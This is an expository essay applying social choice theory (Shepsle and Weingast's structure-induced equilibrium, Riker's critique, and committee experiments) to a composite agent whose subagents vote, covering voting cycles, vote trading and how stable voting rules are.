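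In a second example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge and can choose how much to spend on the new one. Because the old bridge isn't a point on the scale of new bridges, majority preferences can cycle even though every subagent's preferences over new bridges are single-peaked. Suppose the subagents' ideal spending levels are 2, 5 and 9, and each likes the old bridge exactly as much as a new one 2.5 units from its ideal. Then a new bridge costing 5 beats one costing 7, the one costing 7 beats the old bridge, and the old bridge beats the one costing 5. Under pure majority rule, the composite would never settle. If the department makes a single proposal, it asks for 7.5, the subagents at 5 and 9 vote for it, and the voting ends.

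The decisive subagent isn't always the median one. If each subagent considers the old bridge as good as a new one 2 units from its ideal, the department can get 7, the most that the subagent at 5 will accept. If the old bridge is slightly better, equal to a new one 1.9 units from each ideal, no new bridge is acceptable to both the subagent at 5 and the subagent at 9. The department then needs the vote of the subagent at 2, which will accept at most 3.9.

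Romer and Rosenthal note that a controlled agenda always produces a decision, and compare it to dictatorship, which also keeps the effort of deciding low. The comparison is fair, because an equilibrium shows only that nobody can change the outcome within the rules. If subagent 3 could impose (2, 3) by decree, the outcome would be as stable as when it is the sole proposer, and just as far from what subagents 1 and 2 want. Letting the other subagents vote protects them when there is one issue and a decent fall-back, as in the third row of the table, but much less when the proposer can combine several issues and keep making proposals.

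### Committee power in the US Congress

The House and Senate seldom overrule their committees. Members often explain this as mutual deference. They leave farming to the agriculture committee, for example, and expect other members to defer to their own committees in return. Shepsle and Weingast objected that members would often gain by breaking this understanding, so some rule had to enforce it. They had made a similar objection to vote trading.

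Neither gatekeeping nor the right to propose seemed strong enough to give a committee control over a bill. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. Once a committee has released a bill, the House can usually amend it.

Their answer was a veto at the end of the process. In the earlier example, suppose subagent 3 can restore the status quo after the others have amended its bill. It would veto (2.1, 0), so a vote for that amendment is in effect a vote for the status quo. Subagent 2 prefers the bill to the status quo, so it votes against the amendment, even though it likes the amendment better than the bill. To an onlooker this would look like deference. But subagent 2 will still support (2.4, 1.1). Subagent 3 likes that proposal less than its own bill but more than the status quo, so subagent 2 knows subagent 3 won't veto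 it.

Shepsle and Weingast traced this veto in Congress to the conference committee. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, each can send a delegation to negotiate a common text. A majority of each delegation must sign it, and the chambers then vote on it without amendments. If members of the original committees fill the delegations, they can block changes the full chamber made to their bill.

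Records for 1981 to 1983 suggest that committees did fill the conference delegations with their own members. On ordinary legislation, members from outside the responsible committees made up less than 1% of House delegates and about 1% of senators. Outsiders were included once in those three years on appropriations bills and never on budget resolutions. These figures show that committees were in a position to use a veto, but not how often the prospect of a veto changed a vote. About three quarters of public laws didn't go to conference, though nearly all major bills did.

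Keith Krehbiel replied in the same journal a few months later. He argued that committees had never had a veto that their chamber couldn't get around, and that the chambers constrain them heavily. Shepsle and Weingast defended their model in the exchange, published as *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast, 1987).

Shepsle and Weingast's original article already mentioned several ways around the veto. The chambers can send amendments back and forth instead of holding a conference, and they can appoint new delegates if the first ones fail to agree. The Speaker also has some discretion over who represents the House, and they admitted in a note that they could cite no explicit rule requiring him to choose committee members. They had set out to replace an informal norm of deference with something enforceable, but their explanation still depends on the norm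 that the Speaker chooses committee members.

It is unclear whether a majority can use the discharge petition to bypass a committee. *The House Discharge Procedure and Majoritarian Politics* (2007) argues that the procedure is far from purely majoritarian, because a bill's supporters also need either the Speaker or a majority of the Rules Committee on their side to be sure of a floor debate. But a 2016 Brookings paper on immigration reform argues that even the threat of a petition gives a majority more power over the agenda. If so, the number of successful petitions understates their effect.

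Shepsle and Weingast pointed out that discharged bills almost never became law, as one would expect if committees could still kill them later. The record has since become less one-sided. ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) reports that petitions were once rare but have succeeded eight times in the Congress that began in 2025. One of them forced a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Free Press Journal's *Epstein Files Row* reports that the bill passed the House by 427 to 1, after its sponsors used the petition to bypass the Speaker, and that the president signed it. This is good evidence that a determined majority can overcome gatekeeping, but weaker evidence about a committee's veto in conference, because a bill that both chambers pass in the same form never goes to conference.

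Both sides can accept that bypassing a rule has to be harder than winning an ordinary vote. Shepsle and Weingast themselves observed in *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice* (1981) that if a simple majority could suspend the rules, the result would be the same as under pure majority rule. A discharge petition needs only a simple majority of the House, but its supporters must sign publicly and then wait at least seven legislative days before they can call for a vote, which gives the leadership time to respond.

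## When the rules fail to produce an equilibrium

Even if no majority can suspend the rules, single-issue jurisdictions and a germaneness rule don't always produce an equilibrium. Shepsle's theorem guarantees one only if every issue is a continuous scale, every combination of values is possible, and the subagents' preferences have a suitable shape. It also assumes that subagents vote on each proposal separately, without looking ahead to later votes or trading votes across issues. If one of these assumptions fails, the composite may cycle again, or it may have so many equilibria that the rules hardly narrow down the outcome.

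### Linked yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a composite has to decide whether to take on a project and whether to buy a tool. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the project first, so 10 means taking on the project without buying the tool. Three subagents rank the four outcomes as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 |
| Subagent 2 | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
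| Subagent 3 | 11 | 10 | 00 | 01 |

None of the subagents has separable preferences. Subagents 2 and 3 want the tool only if the composite takes on the project, and subagent 1 wants the project only if the composite doesn't buy the tool. Under a germaneness rule, a proposal may change only one of the two decisions, but such proposals are enough to produce a cycle.

| Status quo | Winning proposal | Decision changed | In favour |
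|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | Project | 1 and 3 |
| 10 | 11 | Tool | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 11 | 01 | Project | 1 and 2 |
| 01 | 00 | Tool | 2 and 3 |

If any subagent may make proposals on either decision, the composite never settles. This couldn't happen if the subagents' preferences were separable, because the majority's choices on the two decisions would be stable together.

Jurisdictions sometimes stop the cycle. If only subagent 2 may make proposals about the project, 00 is stable, because subagent 2 doesn't want to replace it with 10. Giving subagent 3 control of the project makes 11 stable, and giving subagent 1 control of the tool makes 01 stable. But if subagent 1 controls the project and either of the others controls the tool, no outcome is stable. Under the assumptions of Shepsle's theorem, an equilibrium would exist no matter who controlled each issue.

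The theorem doesn't apply because the composite can't settle a yes-or-no decision halfway. Suppose it could, by choosing a smaller project and a cheaper tool, and that each subagent's utility is 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four outcomes, from best to worst, and changes linearly as either decision moves from no to yes. Going halfway on both decisions would be an equilibrium. Subagent 2 would want a smaller project and subagent 3 a larger one, but subagent 1 would be indifferent, so neither change would get two votes. Only subagent 1 would want to change the tool. The cycle therefore needs both linked preferences and decisions that the composite can't divide.

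Linked decisions can trap even a composite whose subagents agree about everything. Suppose a composite uses an old file format and an old program, and all three subagents would like to replace both. The new program can't read the old format, and the old program can't read the new one, so replacing only one is worse than changing nothing. Each change loses unanimously when proposed alone, and the germaneness rule forbids proposing them together, so the composite keeps the old format and the old program.

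### Other gaps in the theorem

Some combinations of values may be impossible. If a composite must divide exactly ten hours between two tasks, it can't change the time for one task without changing the other. No germane proposal is possible, so every division is an equilibrium. Allowing the composite to spend less than ten hours may not help. Suppose every subagent always wants more time for each task but thinks an equal split is best. If the composite spends all ten hours on the first task, it can't add time to the second, and the subagents would all vote against spending less on the first, even though they would all prefer an equal split. De Donder and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the choice on one issue never limits the choice on another.

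The theorem also requires that an outcome between two others be better than the worse of the two. A subagent that thinks a task is worth doing fully or not at all violates this condition. Suppose the composite can spend 0, 5 or 10 hours on a task. Subagent 1 wants to spend as little time as possible, so it ranks these 0, 5, 10. Subagent 2 ranks them 5, 10, 0, and subagent 3, which has all-or-nothing preferences, ranks them 10, 0, 5. By majority vote, 0 beats 5, 5 beats 10, and 10 beats 0. This is the original cycle over A, B and C, but within a single issue, where a germaneness rule has no effect. The preferences of subagents 1 and 2 are single-peaked, so one all-or-nothing subagent is enough to cause the cycle.

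The equilibrium can disappear when several subagents share a jurisdiction over several issues and decide by majority what to propose. In the spatial example, if all three subagents sit on a committee that controls both issues, the composite is back at pure majority rule, and for any outcome some pair is entitled to propose an alternative that both members prefer. A jurisdiction that covers several issues doesn't always remove the equilibrium, though. When subagent 3 is the sole proposer on both issues, its ideal point is stable.

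In 1992, the political scientist Douglas Dion used counterexamples to show where the theorem stops working. Shepsle's result remains true under its assumptions, but the counterexamples mean that the designer of a composite can't assume that dividing the issues among committees will make its decisions stable. The designer also has to check whether the issues are divisible and whether the subagents' preferences on each issue have a single peak.

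### Voters who anticipate later votes

Foresight can end a cycle if the composite votes only once on each issue. Suppose the status quo is 00 in the example with the project and the tool, and the composite votes on the project first. Foresighted subagents know that accepting the project will lead to 11 and that rejecting it will lead to 00, because subagents 2 and 3 don't want the tool by itself. So the first vote is effectively between 00 and 11, and subagents 1 and 3 choose 11.

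| Order of voting | Short-sighted subagents | Foresighted subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Project, then tool | 11 | 11 |
| Tool, then project | 10 | 01 |

When the tool comes first, short-sighted subagents reject it and then accept the project. Foresighted subagents see that rejecting the tool will lead to 10 and accepting it will lead to 01. Subagents 1 and 2 prefer 01, so they vote for the tool, although subagent 2 would rather have no tool if the project were ruled out. With foresighted subagents, whoever chooses the order chooses between subagent 3's favourite outcome and subagent 1's. If the composite reopened the matter after either outcome, a majority would still vote to change one decision.

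Foresight also lets the composite move away from the old format and old program it was stuck with. If the subagents vote first on the format and then on the program, they all vote for the new format because they know the new program will follow.

In 1972, Gerald Kramer studied foresighted voting on several issues. When preferences are separable, neither foresight nor the order of the votes changes the outcome. The last vote goes to the median favourite on that issue, whatever the composite decided before. Because an earlier vote can't influence it, a subagent has no reason to vote against its own preference in the vote before the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote in turn, so the composite ends up at the median on every issue.

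Linked preferences remove this protection. In 1981, Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analyzed the problem for voters who correctly predict how each decision will affect later ones. A subagent with this foresight must judge a proposal on the first issue together with the result it will produce on the second. Even if the subagent's preferences on the first issue are single-peaked when the second is held fixed, they may have two peaks when the subagent considers the later vote.

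An example shows how this can destroy an equilibrium. Suppose a composite chooses a number x between 0 and 2, then a number y between 0 and 2. Each subagent wants to make a penalty as small as possible:

- Subagent 1's penalty is x² + (y − x)².
- Subagent 2's penalty is (x − 1)² + (x + y − 2)².
- Subagent 3's penalty is (x − 1.2)² + 2y².

Subagent 1 wants x to be low and y to match x. Subagent 2 wants x to be near 1 and x and y to add up to 2, while subagent 3 always wants y to be 0. These preferences satisfy all the assumptions of Shepsle's theorem, and the only issue-by-issue equilibrium is (1, 1). With y fixed at 1, the subagents' favourite values of x are 0.5, 1 and 1.2, so the median is 1. With x fixed at 1, their favourite values of y are 1, 1 and 0, so the median is again 1.

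Now suppose they vote on x first and look ahead. For any x, their favourite values of y are x, 2 − x and 0, so in the second vote they will choose the smaller of x and 2 − x. Their choice of x therefore also determines y. The table gives the penalties for three possible choices.

| x | y after the second vote | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.04 |
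| 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0.64 |

Subagents 1 and 3 prefer x = 0 to x = 1, subagents 1 and 2 prefer x = 1 to x = 2, and subagents 2 and 3 prefer x = 2 to x = 0. Every value in between also loses to some other value, so the first vote has no stable result. Subagent 3 causes the cycle. Its favourite x is 1.2, but it prefers both x = 0 and x = 2 to x = 1 because a middle value of x leads to a high y, which it dislikes. These subagents look ahead to the vote on y. If they were short-sighted and kept returning to each issue, they could settle at (1, 1).

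De Donder and colleagues compare simultaneous and sequential voting on two issues. In a simultaneous equilibrium, each issue is at the majority's choice given the other. In sequential voting, voters decide one issue first, anticipating the vote on the second. Under some conditions the two procedures give the same outcome, even when voters' preferences on one issue depend on the other.

One such case is a population whose members differ in a single trait, where people with more of the trait want more of both policies. The person with the median trait then has the deciding vote on each policy, whatever the level of the other, and there is exactly one simultaneous equilibrium. If having more of one policy also makes people want more of the other, sequential voting leads to the same outcome in either order. People with more of the trait gain relatively more from an increase in the first policy,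 and the resulting increase in the second policy reinforces the difference. So the first vote still divides people by their trait, and the median person decides it too.

The order of the votes matters in another of their examples, which economists have used to study how nations form. A community chooses how much to spend on a public facility and where to put it, and people want it close to them. If the vote on spending comes first, the result is the same as in the simultaneous version, because each person's favourite location doesn't depend on the budget and the person with the median location will decide the second vote. But if the vote on location comes first, it affects who decides the budget. People near the facility want to spend more than people far away, and choosing another site changes who is near. Voters who look ahead may therefore support a site that isn't their favourite to give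 someone else the deciding vote on spending.

De Donder and colleagues find that when voters differ in both their ideal points and the relative weight they give to the issues, some simultaneous equilibria aren't any voter's favourite outcome. A composite could therefore settle on a combination that is no subagent's first choice, because a majority supports each part.

Both versions either end after a fixed number of decisions or look for a point where further votes would change nothing. Anesi and Seidmann, in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, study a committee that keeps amending a default policy until those entitled to make proposals cannot or will not change it. This resembles Shepsle and Weingast's definition of an equilibrium, but the members judge a proposal by where it will eventually lead. An outcome can then survive even when a majority prefers an available alternative, because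 that majority expects the alternative to lose to something worse. This stability depends on what the members expect of one another as well as on who may propose what.

### Deals across issues

Vote trading can upset the equilibrium even when preferences are separable. The standard example is the pork barrel, in which each legislator wants a project for her own district and everyone shares the cost. Shepsle and Weingast used a pork-barrel model in 1981 to show how deals across issues affect stability. A version with three subagents is enough to show the problem.

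Suppose each of the three subagents has one project, which costs 3 units and gives that subagent a benefit of 4. The three split the cost of each project equally. The table gives each subagent's benefit minus its share of the costs.

| Projects funded | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Projects 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

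As in the earlier example with three projects, each project loses when the composite votes on it separately, so the composite funds nothing. But subagents 1 and 2 can agree to vote for each other's projects, which gives each of them 2. A germaneness rule can't stop them, because every proposal they vote on concerns a single project.

The deal isn't stable either. Subagent 3 can offer to help subagent 1 cancel project 2, which leaves subagent 1 with 3 instead of 2 and subagent 3 with −1 instead of −2. Subagents 2 and 3 would then gain by cancelling project 1, and the composite would be back where it started. If subagents can leave deals for better ones, they bring back the cycle that the rule was meant to prevent. If the first agreement is binding, the cycle stops at the package that subagents 1 and 2 chose, and the outcome depends on which pair made a deal first.

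This connection between deals and cycles holds whenever the number of subagents is odd and preferences are separable. Only the median-by-issue outcome can then be a Condorcet winner, because every other outcome loses to a change on a single issue. If a majority could gain by trading votes to replace the median outcome with a package of changes, there is no Condorcet winner. The incentive to get around a germaneness rule is therefore strongest when the rule is needed, because without a Condorcet winner some majority has a reason to trade votes.

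The political scientist Morris Fiorina considered a rule that would make such packages harder to keep together by letting each amendment add or remove only one project. Suppose the composite starts with a bill that funds all three projects. Subagents 1 and 2 each save a unit by removing project 3, so they vote to remove it. Subagents 1 and 3 then remove project 2, and subagents 2 and 3 remove project 1. Nobody can add a project to the empty bill, because two subagents would vote against it. The empty bill is the only equilibrium, though every subagent prefers the bill with all three projects.

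This effect is doubtful if the subagents look ahead. If they expect the removals to go on until nothing is left, subagents 1 and 2 should reject the first removal, because each prefers 1 unit to none. The full bill could then survive. But if the composite holds exactly one vote on each project, foresight doesn't prevent the removals. Preferences are separable, so the last removal passes whatever happened before, and by Kramer's argument so do the earlier ones. The same amendment rule can therefore leave every project in the bill or none, depending on how the voting ends.

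Vote trading can also leave everyone worse off, as William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973. Suppose there are six projects, two for each subagent. Each costs 3 units, shared equally, and now gives its owner only 2.5. Subagents 1 and 2 can trade votes on one project each. Each of them then gains 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and subagent 3 loses 2. If the other two pairs make similar deals, each subagent gains 0.5 from each of its two deals and loses 2 from the deal between the others, for a total of −1. Each pair gains from its own deal whatever the others do, so the subagents would need a joint agreement to stop trading. A rule that made trades impossible would help them all here.

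Shepsle and Weingast thought vote trades were too hard to enforce to explain why legislation lasts. That objection also suggests that trades might not often upset a structure-induced equilibrium. But members traded votes without enforcement in an experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy (2010). The experiment kept decisions anonymous so that members couldn't build personal reputations or favour someone they liked. This was meant to isolate reciprocity, where a member supports those who have voted for her proposals. Vote trading can therefore happen without enforcement or personal reputations if enough members return favours. Subagents that aren't disposed to return favours would need some other reason to keep their promises.

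An outsider might also pay for votes. According to *No Way Out* (2025), when a committee chooses policies through a series of votes between two options, the conditions that protect it from a manipulative agenda are exactly those that let special interests capture it. Three subagents with ideal points at 2, 5 and 9 on a line illustrate how the two problems can be connected. If they vote short-sightedly, no agenda can move the group away from 5. But this stability leaves the subagent at 5 decisive, so an outsider knows whom to pay. Paying that subagent to vote as if its ideal point were 9 moves the median to 9.

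### What committees do under such rules

Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook tested procedural rules on committees in a 1984 experiment. In theory, an issue-by-issue rule limits what members can achieve, but members who can talk freely might agree on a package and then pass it one issue at a time. According to Palfrey's *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014), McKelvey and Ordeshook restricted proposals to one issue at a time and found that outcomes still clustered around the core.

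This result is compatible with two explanations. With an odd number of members and separable preferences, a core point is also the issue-by-issue equilibrium, so a committee should end up there whether it obeys the rule or bargains around it. If the core and the issue-by-issue equilibrium differ, clustering around the core would suggest that the members got around the rule, by bargaining or by looking ahead.

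One of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements shows how researchers can separate the two predictions. The members' indifference curves were ellipses instead of circles, and the core was at (61, 69). Taking the median on one issue and then on the other led to one of two points, depending on the order. Committees could propose changes to both issues at once. Three of the ten committees chose the core exactly, and the average outcome was (60, 72). If outcomes moved towards the medians after an experimenter added an issue-by-issue rule to an arrangement like this, that would be evidence that the rule mattered.

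The effect of communication is also uncertain. In another series, Fiorina and Plott varied how freely members could communicate. Only seven of the 40 committees chose the core exactly, and the share that did so didn't depend on communication. Palfrey takes this finding and McKelvey and Ordeshook's together as evidence that outcomes stay near a core under quite different procedures. That supports the core as a predictor, but it is less helpful for judging rules meant to create stability where there is no core. McKelvey and Ordeshook (1990), in *A Decade of Experimental Research on Spatial Models of Elections and Committees*, still listed the robustness of theoretical results to procedural details and bargaining among the topics researchers understood poorly or modelled imperfectly.

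Gatekeeping has clearer experimental support. Roger Kormendi and Charles Plott (1982) gave one member of a five-member committee the power to block proposals, using preferences from one of the earlier experiments with a core. In theory, this power enlarges the set of stable outcomes from a single point to the line segment between that point and the gatekeeper's ideal point. The gatekeeper was one member in some sessions and a different member in others. Palfrey reports that the outcomes closely matched the predicted segment in both cases. Because only the gatekeeper changed and the preferences stayed the same, the results are strong evidence that a right over proposals can change a committee's decision.

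A committee may reject an outcome that is stable under the rules if its members consider it unfair. Mark Isaac and Plott found that three-member committees with a gatekeeper usually chose the core from a short list of alternatives. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller pointed out that the core in that experiment also gave everyone a reasonable payoff, so they designed a new experiment in which the core and the fair outcome were different. Eight of their ten committees chose the fair outcome, and two chose the core. Committees of five gave similar results, with somewhat more variation.

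Another possible explanation, besides fairness, is Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein's proposal that members ignore gains below some threshold. An outcome is then stable unless every member of some majority can gain more than that amount. Salant and Goodstein estimated the threshold from their own experiment and applied it to earlier ones. In Eavey and Miller's experiment, only the core and the fair outcome were stable by this standard. Members might therefore have stayed at the fair outcome because moving to the core offered some of them too little, even if they cared nothing about fairness.

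Either explanation is a problem for a theory that uses only rankings. Palfrey concludes from the whole series of experiments that the size of people's gains and losses affects what committees choose. A structure-induced equilibrium depends only on who prefers which outcome, so changing the size of the payoffs without changing anyone's ranking shouldn't affect it. This prediction is often wrong for human committees, but it might hold better for subagents that respond to every improvement, however small, and can't compare their gains.

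Rules meant to make outcomes stable can keep a bad status quo in place. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson (1991) charged every committee member a fixed fee whenever a proposal passed. In theory, even a small fee can create a stable outcome where there was none, because some changes are no longer worth the fee. But when the committees had a core, their outcomes were more widely scattered with the fee than without it. Some committees never left the bad status quo they started from. Members seem to have voted against improvements because they feared that further changes would follow, each with its own fee.

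## Who chooses the rules and what enforces them

Every structure-induced equilibrium described so far depends on rules that stay fixed while the subagents vote. But legislatures write their own rules, and a composite agent might do so too. If a majority can change the rules, it may be able to overturn any outcome those rules protect.

People can foresee that different rules lead to different policies, so their preferences over policies become preferences over rules. If majority preferences over policies cycle, majority preferences over rules will too. Riker (1980) raised this problem in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, a year after Shepsle published his model, and Cox and McCubbins (1993) restate the argument in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*.

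### A cycle over rules

The three subagents in the spatial example reached either (2, 0) or (2, 2), depending on the axes used to divide the two issues. A vote on how to divide the issues is therefore a vote between these two outcomes.

A third division completes the kind of cycle that Feld and Grofman described. Let x and y be the hours the composite spends on the first and second tasks, and suppose the subagents vote on x + 2y and on y − 2x. Their favourite values are 0, 4 and 8 for x + 2y, and 0, −8 and −1 for y − 2x. The medians are 4 and −1, which give x = 1.2 and y = 1.4. The table gives each subagent's distance from the three outcomes.

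| The composite votes on | Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| x + 2y and y − 2x | (1.2, 1.4) | 1.84 | 3.13 | 1.79 |
| x + y and y − x | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |

Subagents 1 and 3 prefer (1.2, 1.4) to (2, 0), subagents 2 and 3 prefer (2, 2) to (1.2, 1.4), and subagents 1 and 2 prefer (2, 0) to (2, 2). Each outcome is stable while its division is in force, but a majority would always vote to replace that division. An outsider could run a money pump on this composite by charging for changes to its rules.

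Riker called institutions "congealed tastes", but he still thought political scientists should study them because research can uncover regularities in them. He objected that rules cannot explain stability by themselves, which is consistent with rules slowing change.

### Three replies

Shepsle and Weingast gave three reasons rules might last longer than this argument implies. Groups usually change their rules by some procedure other than a simple majority vote, a failed challenge can leave the challengers worse off, and the existing rules provide a definite status quo, which narrows the alternatives.

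A special procedure would stop the cycle over divisions. If a change needed unanimous consent, all three divisions would be stable, because each change leaves one subagent worse off. But the unanimity requirement is also a rule, so if two subagents can change any rule, they can remove it first and then change the division. The reply therefore leaves Riker's question open for the special procedure itself, unless something other than another rule protects that procedure.

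The US Senate has faced this problem. Its standing rules carry over from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a change to them takes two thirds of the senators present and voting. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, describes how a majority got around the two-thirds requirement in 1975. Senators Walter Mondale and James Pearson wanted to make it easier to end debate. Pearson moved that the Senate take up their proposal and that debate on his motion stop at once. The majority leader objected that the rules forbade this.

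Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who was presiding, put the objection to a vote and announced that if the Senate set it aside, he would follow the procedure in Pearson's motion. Senator James Allen asked how the Senate could follow a motion it had not yet adopted, but a majority set the objection aside anyway. The vote showed that a majority could override the two-thirds rule. In the compromise that followed, the majority chose to keep the threshold for ending debate on rule changes at two thirds of those voting, and lowered it to three fifths of all senators for ordinary business.

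In 1890, House Democrats blocked business by demanding a count of the members present and then refusing to answer to their names. On one vote, 161 members voted yes, 2 voted no and 165 Democrats said nothing, which left the House short of a quorum. Speaker Thomas Reed had the doors locked and counted the silent members as present. A majority of those voting dismissed an appeal against his decision, and two weeks later the House wrote the practice into its rules.

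Challengers may leave a rule alone if changing it would require them to give up more than they would gain. Replacing (2, 0) with (1.2, 1.4) brings subagent 1 only 0.16 closer to its ideal point. If each supporter of a rule change had to give up the equivalent of 0.2 in distance, subagent 1 would vote against it and the composite would stay at (2, 0). But voting on x + 3y and y − 3x would lead to (1.3, 0.9), which brings subagents 1 and 3 more than 0.4 closer to their ideal points, so they would still gain from this division after giving up 0.2. Cox and McCubbins also report a common complaint that such losses "can explain anything". Unless someone measures the losses independently, we can call them large whenever a rule lasts and small whenever it changes.

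A penalty that falls only on failed challenges is weaker, because it doesn't deter a majority that is sure of winning. If someone punishes challengers even when they win, the question of enforcement comes up again, because we need to know who punishes them and why.

With a definite status quo, a new rule has to beat the one in force. This narrows the choice, because each of the three divisions in the table loses to only one of the others. It doesn't stop the cycle, because the division that beats the current one can still replace it.

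An existing rule can be harder to replace when the subagents know where it leads but can't predict the alternatives. Shepsle pointed out in 1986 that Riker's argument assumes each rule leads to a single, known outcome. Suppose the composite is at (2, 0), and the subagents think a new division is equally likely to lead to (1.2, 1.4) or (2, 2). Subagent 1's expected distance would rise from 2 to 2.34 and subagent 2's from 2 to 2.98, so both vote to keep the old division. But if the composite is at (2, 2) and a new division could lead to either of the other two outcomes, both would vote for the change. Uncertainty therefore protects only some rules, and it disappears once the composite has tried the alternatives or if its subagents can calculate where they lead.

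Uncertainty can protect a rule even when most subagents would gain from changing it. Shepsle takes this point from the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Suppose a new rule would give subagent 1 five units. One of the other two would gain one unit and the other would lose two, but nobody knows which. Subagents 2 and 3 each expect to lose half a unit, so they reject a rule that would have helped two of the three. Shepsle thinks this is one reason legislators reluctant to revise a rule may still let a majority break it occasionally. A revision affects every future case, including cases they can't foresee, while a breach affects only one.

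### Equilibrium institutions

Shepsle (1983), in *Institutional Equilibrium and Equilibrium Institutions*, named two kinds of stability that are easy to confuse in this debate. An institutional equilibrium, or structure-induced equilibrium, is an outcome that is stable under given rules. An equilibrium institution is a set of rules that is stable even when people are free to change or break it. The three divisions in the table have three institutional equilibria between them, but none of the divisions is an equilibrium institution if a majority can choose among them.

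Shepsle acknowledges that his 1979 model took the rules as given. He didn't explain where they came from or why they should last, and he assumed that everyone would obey them. In his later account, an outside shock, such as an election that brings in different legislators, can create a majority for new rules. The rules may also contain their own procedure for amendment or temporary suspension, or members may simply break them, as Reed did. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, ask whether rules that people can break, reinterpret and revise are too unstable a foundation for the study of institutions.

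Shepsle accepts that when majority preferences over outcomes are cyclic and each set of rules leads to a single outcome, preferences over rules will also be cyclic, so there may be no equilibrium institution. Yet legislatures seem to be somewhere between chaos and equilibrium. They occasionally revise their rules and fairly often break them, but their policies usually vary only a little around a central tendency. He suggests that explaining this may require a theory of friction, which nobody has yet developed.

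### Voting rules that survive their own use

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) studies when a group would vote to keep its own voting threshold. The group needs at least s votes to replace the status quo, and it uses the same threshold to decide whether to change the threshold. A threshold s is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than s members prefer that threshold to s.

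In the model, the members choose the threshold before they know what else they will vote on. Each expects to favour a change with some probability p, independently of the others. A member gets a utility of 1 if the later vote goes its way and 0 otherwise.

If every member has the same p, they all like simple majority best, even when p is only 0.01 and they nearly always favour the status quo. This is because a member who knows only how many will be on each side is more likely to be on the larger side, whichever that is, so it wants the larger side to win.

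With three subagents, simple majority is self-stable whatever each subagent's probability p of favouring a change. Replacing it would require two of them to prefer the same alternative. A subagent prefers a threshold of one vote only if its odds of favouring a change, p/(1 − p), are greater than the sum of the other two subagents' odds. At most one subagent can meet that condition. The same argument applies to a threshold of three votes, using the odds against favouring a change.

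A group of five subagents may have no self-stable threshold. In an example from Barbera and Jackson, subagents 1, 2 and 3 each favour a change with probability 1/2, subagent 4 with probability 3/8 and subagent 5 with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, subagent 4 prefers three and subagent 5 prefers four.

| Votes needed | Subagents who want a change | New threshold |
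|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | 2 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 5 | all five | 4 |

The composite ends up switching between a threshold of two votes and a threshold of three. It could avoid this by ruling out thresholds below a simple majority, since Barbera and Jackson prove that at least one of the remaining thresholds is always self-stable.

Another remedy is a separate threshold for changing the rules. If the five subagents need three votes for ordinary decisions and four to change that number, the three-vote rule stays, because only three subagents want a lower threshold and one wants a higher one. Barbera and Jackson show that simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing the rule, is self-stable in every group. California had the opposite arrangement until 2000. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but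 a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39, which lowered it to 55%, passed with 53.4%.

Self-stability requires only that the rule in force not lose to another rule. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* deals with a stricter test, under which a rule is inconsistent if it would not choose itself from a set of possible rules. According to Barbera and Jackson, Semih Koray proved that only dictatorial rules pass this test when preferences are varied enough.

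These results answer part of Riker's objection by showing that some rules can survive a vote on themselves, but they rely on two assumptions that may not hold for a composite. The first is that the rules differ only in their thresholds, which lie along a line. Each member's preferences over thresholds are also single-peaked, so majority preferences over them don't cycle. The possible divisions of two issues don't lie along a line, because rotating the axes far enough brings back the original division. The second assumption is that everybody respects the threshold for changing the rules. The Senate majority of 1975 was prepared to disregard it.

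### Rules and vote trades

Shepsle and Weingast preferred rules to vote trading as an explanation of stable laws because no court enforces a trade. But courts usually don't make a legislature follow its own procedures either. Shepsle says that a self-governing group has nothing to put up as a guarantee, so it can break any promise it makes to itself. If rules explain stability better than trades do, they must therefore have some other advantage.

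The two advantages that Shepsle and Weingast named, easier negotiation and wider coverage, also apply to a composite. If ten subagents rely on trades between pairs, 45 pairs may have to bargain over each new set of proposals, while a rule that gives each subagent control over one issue needs only one agreement.

Suppose subagents 1 and 2 agree to support each other's projects, and the cost of subagent 2's project then doubles. Their agreement may not settle whether subagent 1 must still vote for it. If a rule instead gives subagent 2 the right to make proposals about that project, subagent 2 keeps that right whatever the project costs.

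Breaches of a rule are also easier to recognise. Legislators who trade support for particular policies can always argue over whether an amendment is large enough to break the deal. Cox and McCubbins suggest that legislators may find it easier to trade support for procedures, because they can tell whether someone has kept the bargain even though they can't be sure what policies will result. This matters because members can't punish a breach together unless they agree that one has occurred.

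### Rules that enforce themselves

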